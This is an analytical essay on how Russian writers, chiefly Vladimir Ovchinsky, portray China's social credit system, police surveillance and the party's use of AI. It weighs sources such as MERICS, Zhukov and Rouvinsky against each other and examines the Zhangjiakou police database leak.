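# Vladimir Ovchinsky on China's social credit system and AI-enabled social control

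## Ovchinsky, Zavtra and how China's social credit system works

Vladimir Ovchinsky is a Russian criminologist and retired police general who writes for a general readership about crime, security and artificial intelligence. He often writes about China, including its social credit system, a set of government records, blacklists and rewards that tracks whether people, firms and public bodies obey laws and meet obligations. He also covers mass surveillance, the routine collection of data on a whole population through cameras, phones, payments and online activity. Data-driven governance, in which officials use large linked databases and algorithms to make or guide state decisions, underlies both. It is not obvious whether Ovchinsky presents China to Russians as a model to copy, a danger to avoid or simply a case to report, partly because many of his recent posts retell foreign journalism.

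### A police general and his newspaper

Ovchinsky, a Muscovite born in 1955, graduated from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976 and spent the next ten years in the Moscow regional police. He then worked at the ministry's research institute, assisted the interior minister from 1995 to 1997, and headed Interpol's Russian bureau for the next two years. From 2004 to 2011 he advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court. An article on the Estonian-Canadian site eesti.ca confirms his rank of major general and his Interpol post. It also reports an interview in which he accused the FSB, Russia's security service, of continuing the KGB practice of using agents among liberals and patriots to set the two camps fighting.

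Ovchinsky, a criminologist, took an early interest in new technology. His book *Kriminologija i biotechnologii* (2005) deals with criminology and biotechnology, and he has since written about digital technology and crime with Elena Larina. His author page on the Russian site Osobaya Bukva, *Владимир Овчинский*, lists him as vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists.

He has also called himself a student of the Soviet scientist Pobisk Kuznetsov. Life.ru's *«Американцам и китайцам не снилось»* ("Americans and Chinese never dreamed of it", 2026) relays his memories of Kuznetsov's "system of mathematical management of society". Ovchinsky says the system could have run the armed forces and economy of a huge country and was more advanced than American or Chinese work of the time, but that fear of a bad Western reaction stopped it in 1988. Life.ru's only evidence for the comparison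 is Ovchinsky's word, but his account is still a clue to his outlook. Someone who remembers the computerised management of a country as a lost Soviet achievement might admire Chinese practice and see no need to import it.

Many of his posts appear on the website of Zavtra ("Tomorrow"), a Moscow weekly. The writer Alexander Prokhanov founded its predecessor, Den ("The Day"), in 1990. According to East View's *Zavtra Digital Archive*, a guide to the paper for libraries, the authorities closed Den after the political violence of 1993 and Prokhanov revived it under the new name. East View calls the paper radical-conservative, a mix of nationalism, monarchism and Soviet nostalgia, and says it has supported the wars in Chechnya, Georgia and Ukraine. The paper has kept this outlook. Zavtra's *Выпуск №48 (1713)* (2026), the issue of 2 December, leads with a Prokhanov column on Stalin's return to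 Russian life.

Zavtra's readership is harder to establish, because the circulation figures are the paper's own and print sales are a poor guide to who reads a post online. *The Nostalgic Opposition* (Nivat, 1997) described nationalists who wanted the Soviet Union back, and gave a claimed weekly circulation of about 100,000. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, RFE/RL's *From The Fringes Toward Mainstream* reported that the paper claimed a circulation of between 70,000 and 100,000. By then Prokhanov was a regular on state-controlled television, and an editor said that readers were coming to the paper to enlist as fighters in eastern Ukraine. Anton Shekhovtsov, a researcher who called Zavtra "a fascist newspaper", told RFE/RL that the mainstream had become more accepting of it but had not absorbed it. The paper has a long record of hostility to the West and sympathy for a strong state, which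 suggests how it is likely to portray China but is not evidence of Ovchinsky's own views.

### From a planning document to a debtor's blacklist

*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, updated in May 2022, traces the social credit system to bank lending in the early 1990s, when Chinese officials wanted credit ratings for people and small firms without a documented financial history, especially in the countryside. A group of government bodies drafted the first blueprints in 2007. From 2011 the aims grew well beyond finance. Food scandals, pollution, fraud and corruption had fed a complaint that China was a "low trust" society, in which an offender could move to another town or trade and start again.

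In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)", the document that most later accounts refer to. Its main purpose in practice was to enforce existing laws. MERICS stresses that the system creates no new substantive duties for people or companies, although it requires companies to report more.

No single agency runs China's social credit system. MERICS counted 47 institutions involved in shaping it. The State Council coordinates, and the central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, take the lead. Financial, environmental and food-safety regulators keep records in their own fields, as do provinces, cities and courts. Identification numbers link these records. Individuals already had them, and the government issued them to companies and social organisations. The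 system mainly targets companies. For individuals, it largely concerns unpaid debts.

A Chinese court can put a shopkeeper who ignores an order to repay a supplier on its published list of "dishonest" debtors. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2013 and revised in 2017, the court must first find something worse than the unpaid debt, for instance that the shopkeeper has the money and refuses to hand it over, has hidden assets, or has broken the duty to report property. The order to pay includes a warning about the list.

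The listing brings a spending ban, so the shopkeeper may not fly, ride the fastest trains, stay in expensive hotels, buy property, go on holiday or send a child to a high-fee private school. The court first wrote rules of this kind in 2010 and added the fast trains in 2015, so the social credit system's best-known penalty is older than the plan for the system. This may be why *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (Szwajnoch, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the Chinese bureaucracy behind social credit, treats the travel bans as only partly belonging to the system.

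Under social credit, several courts and agencies punish an offender together, where previously only one did. MERICS quotes the Chinese leadership's principle: "Once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". Publishing the debtor list shames the debtor and is supposed to frighten others. If the shopkeeper is also the legal representative of a company, a serious breach by the company can lead to penalties for the shopkeeper too. Officials sometimes go further than the rules allow, and MERICS mentions public schools that refused places to children because their parents were on the debtor list.

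Debtors usually get off the list by paying. Under the court's rules, it must then delete the name within three working days, and the creditor can also ask for the deletion. A debtor who hid assets or obstructed the court stays listed for two years, though the court may extend the term for violence or repeated misconduct, or shorten it if the debtor makes amends. On other blacklists, some entries lapse after a set time. For serious offences, the offender must go through "credit repair", a formal process for restoring a record, and some offenders stay listed indefinitely.

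The databases often disagree with one another, although all this assumes that they match. According to MERICS, only 10 to 25 per cent of the records from various sectoral blacklists effectively reached the central social credit databases. In one case, a foreign company had a serious offence recorded on one official platform and nothing on another. Patchy records make the system easier to slip through but harder to correct, because a person who clears one record may not know where other copies are held.

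### The score that nobody planned

No one calculates a score in the shopkeeper's story. According to MERICS, the planners wanted a digital file on each person's and each firm's compliance with the law. An all-encompassing score for individuals was not part of the original plan, and the institute did not expect one to be introduced. This contradicts the usual description of the system, in both Russian and English, as a social rating that gives each citizen a single number, which rises with good behaviour and falls with bad.

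The error had several sources. China chose 43 pilot cities after 2014, and some local projects used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required. By the time of the MERICS study, the authorities had ended these projects or made participation voluntary. Private companies added to the confusion with their own trust ratings, above all Alibaba's Sesame Credit, which is not part of the government's system. Szwajnoch recalls that in 2019, when hardly anyone had studied social credit, leading media companies were already comparing it with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Analysts followed their lead, as did some articles in respected academic journals.

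The system can do harm even without a single score. It enforces every law, including censorship rules, and officials can stretch the meaning of "credit" because the law does not clearly define it. In Inner Mongolia, parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum were threatened with blacklisting. MERICS also found that the severe penalties fall on only a small number of people and companies. Both points matter when judging a Russian author's account, which may be right about the coercion even if it is wrong about the score.

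More recent work describes several scoring schemes in China, each with its own purpose and run by its own office, but does not support the idea of a universal score. Szwajnoch devotes a chapter to schemes that give points or grades to individuals or households, including local "civility scores", a "personal ecology score" in the city of Lishui, and point-based evaluations of Lishui's teachers. The chapter's title presents them as "solving chosen problems instead of building comprehensive surveillance capabilities".

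The newest account concerns artificial intelligence. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* in October 2026. The South China Morning Post covered it in English, followed by the Indian news agency IANS in *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026). The IANS headline repeats the old mistake of implying that China has a single social rating system, but the report says that agencies and local authorities run a variety of systems rather than one network, and that only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behaviour.

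Lin thinks adding AI could help officials assess risks better, work faster and notice needs that they now miss. Lin's example is a platform in Anhui province that uses shared data to find poor households and get welfare to them. The objections are to officials turning a person's online and offline activity into a score and using it to predict behaviour. Poor data or a badly designed model would produce unfair results, and the people affected could not easily see why. Lin argues that a score may appear to leave legal rights untouched and still change how someone fares with a hospital, a lender or a government programme. Without firm limits on the data and on official power, officials could end up using a risk-management tool to monitor people's behaviour.

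Lin's scenario is a warning about where the system could go. In 2021 MERICS described a much cruder system. Official documents still focused mainly on building databases and getting agencies to share them, and a revised law on administrative penalties indicated that people should review digitally collected evidence. In 2025 the State Council issued a plan that called for gradually introducing AI into government services. The plan covers public administration in general, so it makes Lin's scenario more plausible but doesn't show that anyone has built such a system yet.

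### Cameras and forecasts

Many writers treat social credit, street cameras and police algorithms as parts of one system. ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing’s Capacity for Control?* (2016) is an early Western example. The introduction to this published discussion groups credit scoring with data-sharing between companies and the state, under a question about political control. Szwajnoch found analysts listing social credit alongside the camera systems in Xinjiang, where the state has cracked down on the Uyghur minority.

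The shopkeeper's case shows why social credit, camera surveillance and predictive policing should be kept apart. Social credit attaches consequences to a breach that a court or agency has put on record. Surveillance cameras take in everyone who walks past, whether or not they have committed a breach. In predictive policing, police use software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, and may act before anyone has done anything. According to MERICS, political surveillance is the task of other security programmes, not the social credit system, and those programmes have advanced faster and under far fewer limits. The institute found social credit the least digitised of all China's technology-driven monitoring projects, with people still doing most of the investigating and deciding.

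Current reporting on surveillance fits that division. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly survey by an advocacy group, highlighted two developments in September: a suspected state-linked intelligence operation that misused AI models from the American company Anthropic, and Hong Kong's plan for an AI-powered "City Brain". Neither is a social credit programme. The separation may not last, and Lin worries that prediction will creep into credit records. Still, a text about cameras or forecasting in China should not be counted as one about social credit just because both involve digital technology.

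### How to tell a model from a warning

Ovchinsky treats China as a model only where he recommends, in his own words, that Russia adopt a particular Chinese law, institution or method. Admiration is not enough, because a writer can admire what Chinese engineers have built without wanting anything like it in their own country.

Ovchinsky presents China as a warning only if he names a danger and ties it to the practice he is describing, such as by saying that blacklists punish people unfairly or that Russia would suffer if it copied them. Alarm at China's growing power is not enough, because someone who fears that Russia will fall behind China may conclude that Russia should copy it.

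The text is a case study where Ovchinsky describes Chinese practice without judging it. This reading is the easiest to assign by mistake, because so many of the 2026 texts are digest posts, which appear under his name but mainly translate or retell a foreign article. Ovchinsky (2026), in *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* ("How Xi Jinping plans to conquer the future"), retells a New York Times report by Vivian Wang, and Zavtra files it under "Translations". According to the opening lines, Xi wants AI to rebuild the economy, challenge the United States and keep society under control. A reader could take the last phrase as praise or alarm, but it may be neither, since the thought may belong to the American newspaper. Ovchinsky's choice of the article shows that he thought it worth a Russian reader's time. Evidence of approval or fear would have to come from something he added himself,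 such as a comment, a conclusion or a comparison with Russia.

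## Social credit in Ovchinsky's books and in the Russian debate

Ovchinsky was writing about technology and crime long before 2026, and his older work would be the best place to look for his own views on Chinese social credit. A dozen searches covering Zavtra, the Izborsk Club (a conservative think tank that Prokhanov founded) and likely book titles found no passage on social credit or Chinese policing. That is not many searches, and a passage may well exist in print. Until one is found, there is no basis for attributing to him an opinion from those years on what the system does, whether it reduces crime or whether Russia should copy it.

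Two Russian academics who discussed the system at length do not point to such a text either. Dmitry Zhukov's *Artificial intelligence for society and government* (2020) lists seven works, none by Ovchinsky. Roman Rouvinsky's *Digital transformation, social ranking, and the future of statehood* (2023) explains the Chinese system without citing him. Both articles are still useful as examples of Russian authors judging China quite openly, since Zhukov recommends Chinese methods and Rouvinsky warns against them.

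### What the government ruled out in 2018

Maxim Akimov, a deputy prime minister, had given his view before either of them. In November 2018 he told a technology conference held by the state bank Sberbank that a Chinese-style system was "a fairly obvious threat", but that Russia would manage to avoid it. According to The Moscow Times' *Chinese-Style Social Credit System Is a 'Threat' to Russia, Deputy PM Says* (2018), he also said that the government was not discussing the matter and that Russia had no projects for scoring people's political and social behaviour.

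This is plainly a warning, but Akimov ruled out less than it seems. The newspaper makes the common mistake of describing Chinese social credit as an individual score, and Akimov's remarks about scoring suggest that he pictured it the same way. China has no such score, but it does have linked files, which a government could still build after rejecting scoring.

Russia was planning files of that general kind. The head of IT at the state Pension Fund had recently estimated that the state would have compiled "digital profiles" of 80 per cent of the population by 2025. The state would reportedly use them to record students' successes and failures and pass this information on to future employers. The profiles were part of a $53 billion programme to spread digital technology, and observers were already comparing the plan with China's system. Akimov's assurance did not cover the profiles, and he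 was speaking only about what the government was doing at the time.

### Zhukov's case for copying China

Zhukov, a historian who teaches politics at Tambov State University, points out that social networks, payment systems, shops and clinics already collect and hold the data, and that many of these platforms lie outside the control of any state except the United States. He regards the danger of "total state control" as mostly hypothetical, but considers private ownership of the data and American power over it to be established facts.

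For this he draws on Paul Nemitz, a German lawyer who has written about the concentration of digital power in a few corporations. Nemitz wants detailed regulation, but Zhukov doubts that it can work. In his view, these companies influence how people think and behave without legitimate authority, and no set of rules will turn Google into a Russian or European institution.

Zhukov then argues that people in Russia and the West are already rated. Lenders rate borrowers, universities rate staff and students, and online platforms rate nearly everyone. Facebook has confirmed that it keeps an internal rating of its users' trustworthiness. The criteria are often secret, they differ from person to person, and the public never approved them. If ratings are unavoidable, he would rather have a public authority in charge of them, acting for society as a whole.

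In the most ambitious part of his argument, Zhukov says that Western societies used to defend inequality by claiming that everyone had the same opportunities. He thinks globalisation has undermined that defence and that people now want justice in each particular case. In his view, human officials could never provide this because they can look closely at any one citizen but cannot consider all citizens at once. AI with enough data could, which would allow the state to work out a policy for each person. He concludes that this sort of justice is technically impossible without what he calls "political AI", and that national states must adopt Chinese approaches to the internet and political AI to survive.

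This presents China as a model and leaves no room for doubt. The argument about private ratings is good, and critics of social credit who ignore commercial scoring should answer it. But it supports public control over ratings, which could equally mean a law that forces companies to disclose their criteria or abandon a rating. Justifying a state that grades its citizens takes a further argument, and for that Zhukov mostly relies on the assumption that the state is legitimate and will act for everybody.

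Zhukov's account of China is weaker still. He says the system's main and perhaps only innovation is that it is universal and centralised, whereas MERICS found scattered agencies and databases that did not match. He does quote Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology policy based in the Netherlands, who described social credit as an "ecosystem of initiatives" and a fairly simple tool. He also admits that precise information is scarce and that the system matters more in the economy than in politics. But he then says it probably calculates loyalty, citing the intensive monitoring of internet use in Tibet and Xinjiang. Other Chinese programmes carry out that kind of population surveillance.

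Zhukov also imagines the questions that a person of the future might anxiously ask. Could I board a train if my son were a terrorist? Could I teach after making Russophobic remarks, or count on a decent pension after "liking" posts in favour of a childfree life? He suggests that society might be much better and more stable if citizens at least had to consider such things. His train passenger has done nothing wrong, unlike the shopkeeper on a Chinese debtor list, who has defied a court. MERICS treats the Chinese schools that turned away debtors' children as cases where officials went beyond the rules, whereas Zhukov seems to find some merit in making people fear for their relatives' conduct. In this respect he recommends something harsher than the system he takes as his model.

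### Rouvinsky on rights and databases

Rouvinsky teaches law in Nizhny Novgorod at the Russian presidential academy that trains public officials. The state-run Russian Foundation for Basic Research paid for both his study and Zhukov's, so Russian state money supported sharply opposed opinions of social credit at about the same time.

Rouvinsky begins with ordinary blacklists. Many countries keep lists of disqualified company directors, loan defaulters or football hooligans. Traditionally these lists were separate, so a person barred from running a company could still go to a football match. China's joint punishments connect the lists, so that one entry has consequences in several parts of life. This leads to Rouvinsky's main legal argument. The law may guarantee a citizen the right to buy property or travel, but if officials and companies check a database before allowing either, the citizen's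 entry determines what he or she can actually do. He notes that Chinese law recognises a right to acquire property but also restricts it for people on blacklists.

He expects this to change what citizenship means. Some totalitarian regimes expelled whole classes or races from the nation, but a government with detailed profiles can keep everyone in and sort them into many groups with different permissions and prohibitions. People in the better groups may avoid those in the worse ones, which makes common opposition less likely. Refusals arrive on a screen rather than from a policeman or clerk, so it is hard to tell who made the decision.

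Rouvinsky grants that such systems could save money, shrink the bureaucracy and perhaps reduce crime. But he objects that a state able to predict offences could also predict protests and make them practically impossible. He points out that Western democracy grew out of people's struggles for their rights, and that a perfectly predictable population could not have waged them.

He is more careful with the facts than Zhukov. He says that China has no nationwide personal score and that officials enter much of the information by hand. But he thought a national rating was "just a matter of time", because the city pilots shared the same principles. That prediction has not held up well, since the authorities cut back the pilots and the schemes Szwajnoch described in 2025 were still separate. Rouvinsky's expectation that algorithms would gradually replace manual processing looks more accurate, given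 the Chinese government's 2025 plan for AI in public services.

Rouvinsky's explanation of who wants this control is the weakest part of his article. Working in a Marxist tradition, he suggests that transnational elites are using digital control to keep their power as capitalism reaches its limits. He connects this with the "Great Reset", a programme for the world after Covid that the World Economic Forum promoted, but concedes that he cannot prove directly that these elites share a strategy. By contrast, Pavlova (2020), of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, argues in *Система социального кредита как проявление глубинной политической трансформации в Китае* ("The social credit system as a manifestation of deep political transformation in China") that the system is meant to reform how China is governed and has nothing to do with any plan by a global oligarchy for a "digital dictatorship".

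The history favours Pavlova's account, since China's domestic problems with lending and fraud are enough to explain why officials wanted such a system. But Rouvinsky's legal argument does not depend on the claim about elites, because a debtor who cannot buy a plane ticket is in the same position whatever the list's designers intended.

Tomin and Balayan, in *Цифровой паноптикум* ("The digital panopticon"), look for causes in the type of regime instead. They compare countries and periods to explain why non-democratic states build digital infrastructure for controlling and suppressing society. Rouvinsky would call this too reassuring, because he argues that large companies can do the profiling where political culture restrains a government. Zhukov's view of China is the furthest from Rouvinsky's, but he is just as worried about companies such as Google and Facebook. They disagree about whether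 the state would be any safer than those companies.

### Order and intrusion

Some writers are less enthusiastic than Zhukov and less alarmed than Rouvinsky. Naumenko and Sekretareva, in *Китайская система социального кредита* ("China's social credit system"), ask in their subtitle whether the system is a dystopia or a contributor to public well-being. They describe a technology that assesses the reliability of people, companies, social organisations and state institutions, and uses rewards and punishments to encourage honest, law-abiding conduct, with the aim of raising trust and the quality of life. Their description usefully includes companies and state bodies, which popular accounts tend to omit.

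The best argument for intrusion is that fraud harms people too. In a "low trust" economy, a family that buys unsafe food or a supplier whose customer will not pay suffers because the offender's record is private. If shared records stop a cheat from starting again in the next town, many people benefit. But this depends on the records reducing fraud and default, which a statement of the system's aims cannot establish. Zhukov offers no figures on either.

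Kabirova (2025), at the foreign ministry's university in Moscow, deals with digital control more broadly, including its effects on political stability, national sovereignty and law and order in China. She considers the subject timely because the role of these tools in Chinese society is changing. Anyone weighing order against intrusion has to ask whether Chinese people accept such control, since outsiders who call a system oppressive should care what the people living under it think. But acceptance is hard to measure in a country that punishes some kinds of dissent, and people can hardly have accepted a blacklist they have not heard of. Rouvinsky says most people know nothing of these systems until one interferes with their lives, and that governments rarely invite citizens to discuss what the systems are for.

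Ovchinsky's career does not reliably show where he would stand on social credit. He accused the FSB of planting agents among political groups, so he does not trust every use of state power, though a retired police general might be expected to put order first.

### Whether a sanction needs a court

Zhukov gives no role to courts or appeals in his scheme. Grafov (2020), of the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow, describes a system that relies little on either in *Система социального рейтинга в КНР* ("The social rating system in the PRC"). He says that social credit has grown from a remedy for dishonesty in business into a tool of social management, with which the authorities can record illegal and improper behaviour and apply measures to citizens automatically.

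The words "improper" and "automatically" are both questionable. The travel ban on debtors, the system's most famous sanction, starts with a court, so a Russian author who says that an algorithm bans debtors from flying has misunderstood it. MERICS found little automation anywhere in the system. Grafov is more accurate about some of the local points schemes, which did go beyond the law, and about penalties that agencies rather than courts impose, so whether the description is right depends on the list.

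Automation would make the problem Grafov describes more real. Rouvinsky fears that software could restrict a person's rights or services without any official making a decision, leaving the person with nobody to argue with. Two lawyers at a legislation institute attached to the Russian government are interested in the same problem. *Approaches to the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Application in Law Enforcement* (Stepanov and Stepanov, 2025) compares the Chinese approach with American and European ones, and its keywords include the protection of citizens' rights and a legal mechanism for appealing decisions. Its subject is much closer to Ovchinsky's own field of policing than social credit is.

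Prediction raises a harder problem. In November 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT.com published *Учёные предупредили, что ИИ может превратить социальный рейтинг Китая в систему слежки за гражданами* (2026) ("Scientists warned that AI could turn China's social rating into a system for spying on citizens"). It reports that a Chinese researcher, apparently Lin Jianxing, fears that algorithms will start to assess predicted behaviour as well as real acts. A court can examine whether a debtor hid money, but it has much less to examine if the penalty rests on a prediction that the debtor will do so next year.

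As a former adviser at Russia's Constitutional Court, Ovchinsky must have known these arguments about rights and procedure well. It is unknown whether he applied them to China.

### Whether the system suits Russia

Some Russian lawyers have treated adopting social credit in Russia as a practical question. Goncharov and Petrenko, in *The System of Social Trust (Social Rating) in China*, write about the "problems and prospects of implementation" in the Russian Federation. Zhukov thinks adopting it would be natural, because Russians and many Western peoples share the idea of justice behind it. He also says that China is using familiar Western methods, since governments in Europe, America and Russia have managed by numerical targets for decades. If he is right, the common objection that social credit belongs to Chinese culture and could not work elsewhere is much weaker. But he shows only that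 Russians might find the idea familiar. A Russian version would also need courts, officials and databases good enough to keep innocent people off the lists, and he does not examine whether Russia has them.

Rouvinsky doubts that Russia needs to import anything. He lists projects already under way that he finds "suspiciously reminiscent" of social credit, though he allows that they may have no direct link with China. A government order of 30 May 2020 provided for an information system to monitor whether migrants comply with the law, including a "digital profile of a foreign national". Migrants' chances of signing a work contract or getting permission to stay were expected to depend on this profile. Under a law of December 2020, the state began to connect the system Russians use to identify themselves for online public services with a national biometric database. Another federal project provided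 for profiles of individuals and organisations, and for predictive analytics to help inspectors decide where to inspect.

Only the migrant scheme closely resembles a blacklist, because it would tie what a person may do to their record. Rouvinsky compares the online identification system to India's Aadhaar, a biometric register that covers nearly all of India's population. So Russia could end up with something like social credit by linking its own databases, without any minister proposing to copy China and without breaking Akimov's promise about scores.

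Ovchinsky's admiration in 2026 for Kuznetsov's Soviet system gives at least a hint of what he might think on this question. It shows an enthusiasm for computerised government close to Zhukov's, though his model is a Soviet one rather than the Chinese one Zhukov favours.

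## Surveillance and party control in Ovchinsky's 2026 posts on China

Surveillance, unlike social credit, is discussed in a text that carries Ovchinsky's name, the 26 September post *How Xi Jinping plans to conquer the future*. The post is based on Vivian Wang's New York Times report of three days earlier. Most of it concerns industrial policy, and its few sentences on surveillance are blunt.

### What the post tells Russian readers

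The story opens in a technology park on former farmland, where in February 2026 Xi Jinping watched two robotic arms slowly thread a needle. Hundreds of companies developing chips and AI models have offices there, and the city gives them free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. The exhibits include brain implants that might help paralysed patients speak, and chips for nuclear missiles. Xi said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on the most important tasks.

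Economists estimate that Chinese state funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. The $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year, while private investors in the United States put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. It also covers only investment in companies, so it can't be used to estimate police spending on surveillance.

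Wang found that Chinese officials hardly mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could think and learn at least as well as people do. They have more immediate aims. Robots could replace retiring workers, and poor villagers could consult digital avatars of the best city doctors. The post's next sentence describes, in the same tone, how the authorities could more easily find out where citizens are, what they say and perhaps even what they feel.

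The history in the post goes back to June 2014, when Xi spoke to China's leading scientists about a prediction in a paper that China would be the largest market for intelligent robots. He said China should also be the leading producer. Pan Yunhe, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, then gathered a group to draft a long-term strategy. He argued that China's huge population provided both data for training models and demand for the products. Parts of the 2017 national AI plan followed his wording almost exactly.

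According to the post, Beijing thought from the start that AI, like the internet, could strengthen the Communist Party. It expected economic growth to keep people content and closer monitoring to help the party head off unrest. But AI also threatens the party, because chatbots could weaken its control of information and job losses could lead to protests. Regulators have therefore set strict rules on what chatbots may say and banned AI companions for children. Courts have warned employers against blindly replacing workers with machines, and the authorities have stopped some leading AI entrepreneurs from leaving the country.

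### Separating Ovchinsky from Wang

Very little of this can be Ovchinsky's own. He names Wang, her newspaper and the date, and adds that she shows how the Chinese leader's wish is becoming reality. The subtitle under his headline uses almost the same phrase, with AI as the means. These passages are the most likely to be his own words, and they address whether Xi's programme is working but not whether it is desirable.

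The post's first two sentences, which include the line about keeping society under control, read like the summary that newspapers print beneath a headline, and may be a translation of one. The headline looks warlike in English but may also be a plain translation, because the Russian verb *zavoevat* can mean either "conquer" or "win", and "win the future" is a stock phrase of American politics. Only a line-by-line comparison with Wang's English text would show what Ovchinsky cut, added or worded more strongly.

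Ovchinsky's punctuation makes it even harder to tell which words are Wang's. The quotation marks open after Wang's name and close two short paragraphs later, after the mention of robotic arms. The rest is evidently still Wang's reporting, but it falls outside the quotation marks, so a reader who skims could easily take the judgement about AI and party power for Ovchinsky's own.

Ovchinsky's other digest posts of 2026 follow the same format, with a foreign newspaper and a date near the top, a long retelling, and scattered italics. Zavtra's categories do not help distinguish Ovchinsky's words from those of his sources. The paper puts the 26 September post under "Translations", along with *ИИ стал умнее людей?* ("Has AI become smarter than people?"), a Washington Post digest from earlier that month. But it puts *ИИ с думой о будущем* ("AI with a thought for the future"), from October, under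 Ovchinsky's own blog, though that post relays a New York Times essay by Linda Kinstler just as closely.

Some of the wording may come from translation software. *Новые модели ИИ в США и Китае* ("New AI models in the US and China"), posted in July, describes Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, as "anthropogenic". The September digest describes OpenAI's Astra as a system designed to work with computers in almost the same way as with people, where the English presumably meant that it uses a computer much as a person would. These look like translation errors that nobody corrected, so a single adjective is weak evidence of Ovchinsky's opinions.

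The italics seem more promising as evidence of Ovchinsky's views. In the post's account of Xi's plans and their origins, the italicized parts are Xi's remark that China's strength lies in choosing a direction and keeping to it, his support for open-source models, and the passage on chatbot rules, courts and travel bans. The lines about watching citizens are in ordinary type. One could conclude that Ovchinsky has little interest in surveillance and admires a state that can steer its industries, which would be consistent with his regret over the loss of Kuznetsov's Soviet management system.

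But the italics in other posts appear to highlight striking facts for people in a hurry. In *Революция ИИ* ("The AI revolution"), a New York Times digest from July, they mark an estimate that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, and a comparison with the Manhattan Project. In the Astra post they mark OpenAI's boasts about its product. An editor at Zavtra may have added them. The italics are therefore weak evidence of what Ovchinsky thinks about China.

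### Where people are

Ovchinsky passed on Wang's claims about monitoring without a caveat, so they are worth checking regardless of who is speaking. The claim about location has the best support.

In January 2026 Mark Hofer, a cybersecurity specialist and journalist living in Amsterdam, came across a police control panel on the open internet. Its login page already had a username and password filled in. The New York Times published an investigation on 2 August, and the Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) retold it the next day in *«Зашел на сайт — а там мое фото и номер паспорта»* ("I went to the site, and there was my photo and passport number"). The panel tracked foreigners in the northern city of Zhangjiakou. It displayed about 700 foreign residents, and the full database had nearly 12,000 records, including those of more than 300 foreign journalists. Some of the people in it had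 never been to the city. Within minutes Hofer found his own photograph, which Chinese immigration officials had taken.

A profile could include hospital visits, fuel payments, flights and train journeys, down to the seat number. Cameras had followed a Mongolian woman from her housing complex to supermarkets, restaurants and shopping centres, and some entries noted that facial recognition was used. The platform also sorted people by politics, grouping Americans, Britons, Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders as the "Five Eyes", after their countries' intelligence alliance. It had separate categories for people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, foreign students and "key persons", a term that Chinese agencies often apply to activists.

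The reporters checked the details of seven people, including Hofer, and found the passport and personal data genuine. They linked the platform to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells robots and surveillance equipment to the police and had applied in 2023 to patent a nearly identical interface. Neither the company nor the Zhangjiakou police answered their questions.

This is strong evidence that Chinese police can assemble a person's movements from many sources, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so. Nobody knows how heavily officers used the platform, although its logs recorded visits from eight police stations in the city and three units elsewhere. Some fields were empty or held test text, so the developers had probably not finished the platform. It was built around foreigners, whereas Wang was writing about Chinese citizens, though the database also listed Chinese guests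 of a local ski resort, with photographs and full names.

The database was also badly guarded. Greg Walton of the Canadian research company SecDev Group sees the leak as a natural result of the rapid growth of this surveillance, because every new system, contractor or supplier adds a place where data can be copied or left exposed. This risk is a practical objection to collecting so much data, and it should matter to a police general like Ovchinsky whatever his views on privacy.

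A second case concerns surveillance abroad. In November, the Russian technology site CNews (2026) published *Китай устроил массовую ИИ-слежку за своими гражданами по всему миру* ("China has set up mass AI surveillance of its citizens around the world"). Citing the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading, the article reports that the Communist Party uses AI and big data to track ethnic Chinese in other countries. Officials reportedly look for people who could be useful to China or become spies, and in some cases use the information to plan influence operations against senior figures in the AI industry.

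CNews's headline is about China's own citizens, but its article is about ethnic Chinese, many of whom hold other passports and have no obligations to Beijing. The Russian reader also gets the evidence third-hand at best, since a news site like Dark Reading usually reports other people's research. Until someone explains how the system works and how many people it covers, this case deserves much less weight than the Zhangjiakou database, where reporters could match records to real passports.

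### What people say and feel

AI has changed how China's censors work. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), human reviewers at government agencies and technology companies once did most of the monitoring and deleting. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and automated systems now do much of that work, in private messages as well as public posts. In one case, a man sent a message that his colleague never received, and another user who tried the same phrase confirmed that software had blocked it.

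The strict chatbot rules in Ovchinsky's post are also real, and their effects are visible in the chatbots' answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that testers asked three Chinese chatbots about China's place in a world index of press freedom, where it ranked 178th out of 180 countries in 2025. DeepSeek apologised and said it had not been trained to answer. Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and said that the government guarantees freedom of expression. Ernie dismissed the organisation behind the index as a Western political instrument. *Controlling information in the age of AI* traces this uniformity to 2023, when Beijing tightened its control of the sector.

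The Zhangjiakou profiles do not measure emotion, however, and blocked messages and evasive chatbots do not show what anyone feels. Wang's "perhaps" is therefore important, and Ovchinsky's version keeps it.

The broader claim that the party wants AI for control is better supported. European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* describes a Politburo study session on governing the internet, held on 28 November 2025, at which the leadership embraced AI as one of the tools. A day after Wang's report appeared, VandeHei (2026) reached much the same view in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describing Chinese leaders as obsessed with state control and with getting AI into use, and as worried above all that it might turn against the regime. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, had just warned publicly of "cognitive warfare against China". The agreement between two American journalists in the same week is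 modest corroboration, and the Politburo's own agenda is stronger evidence.

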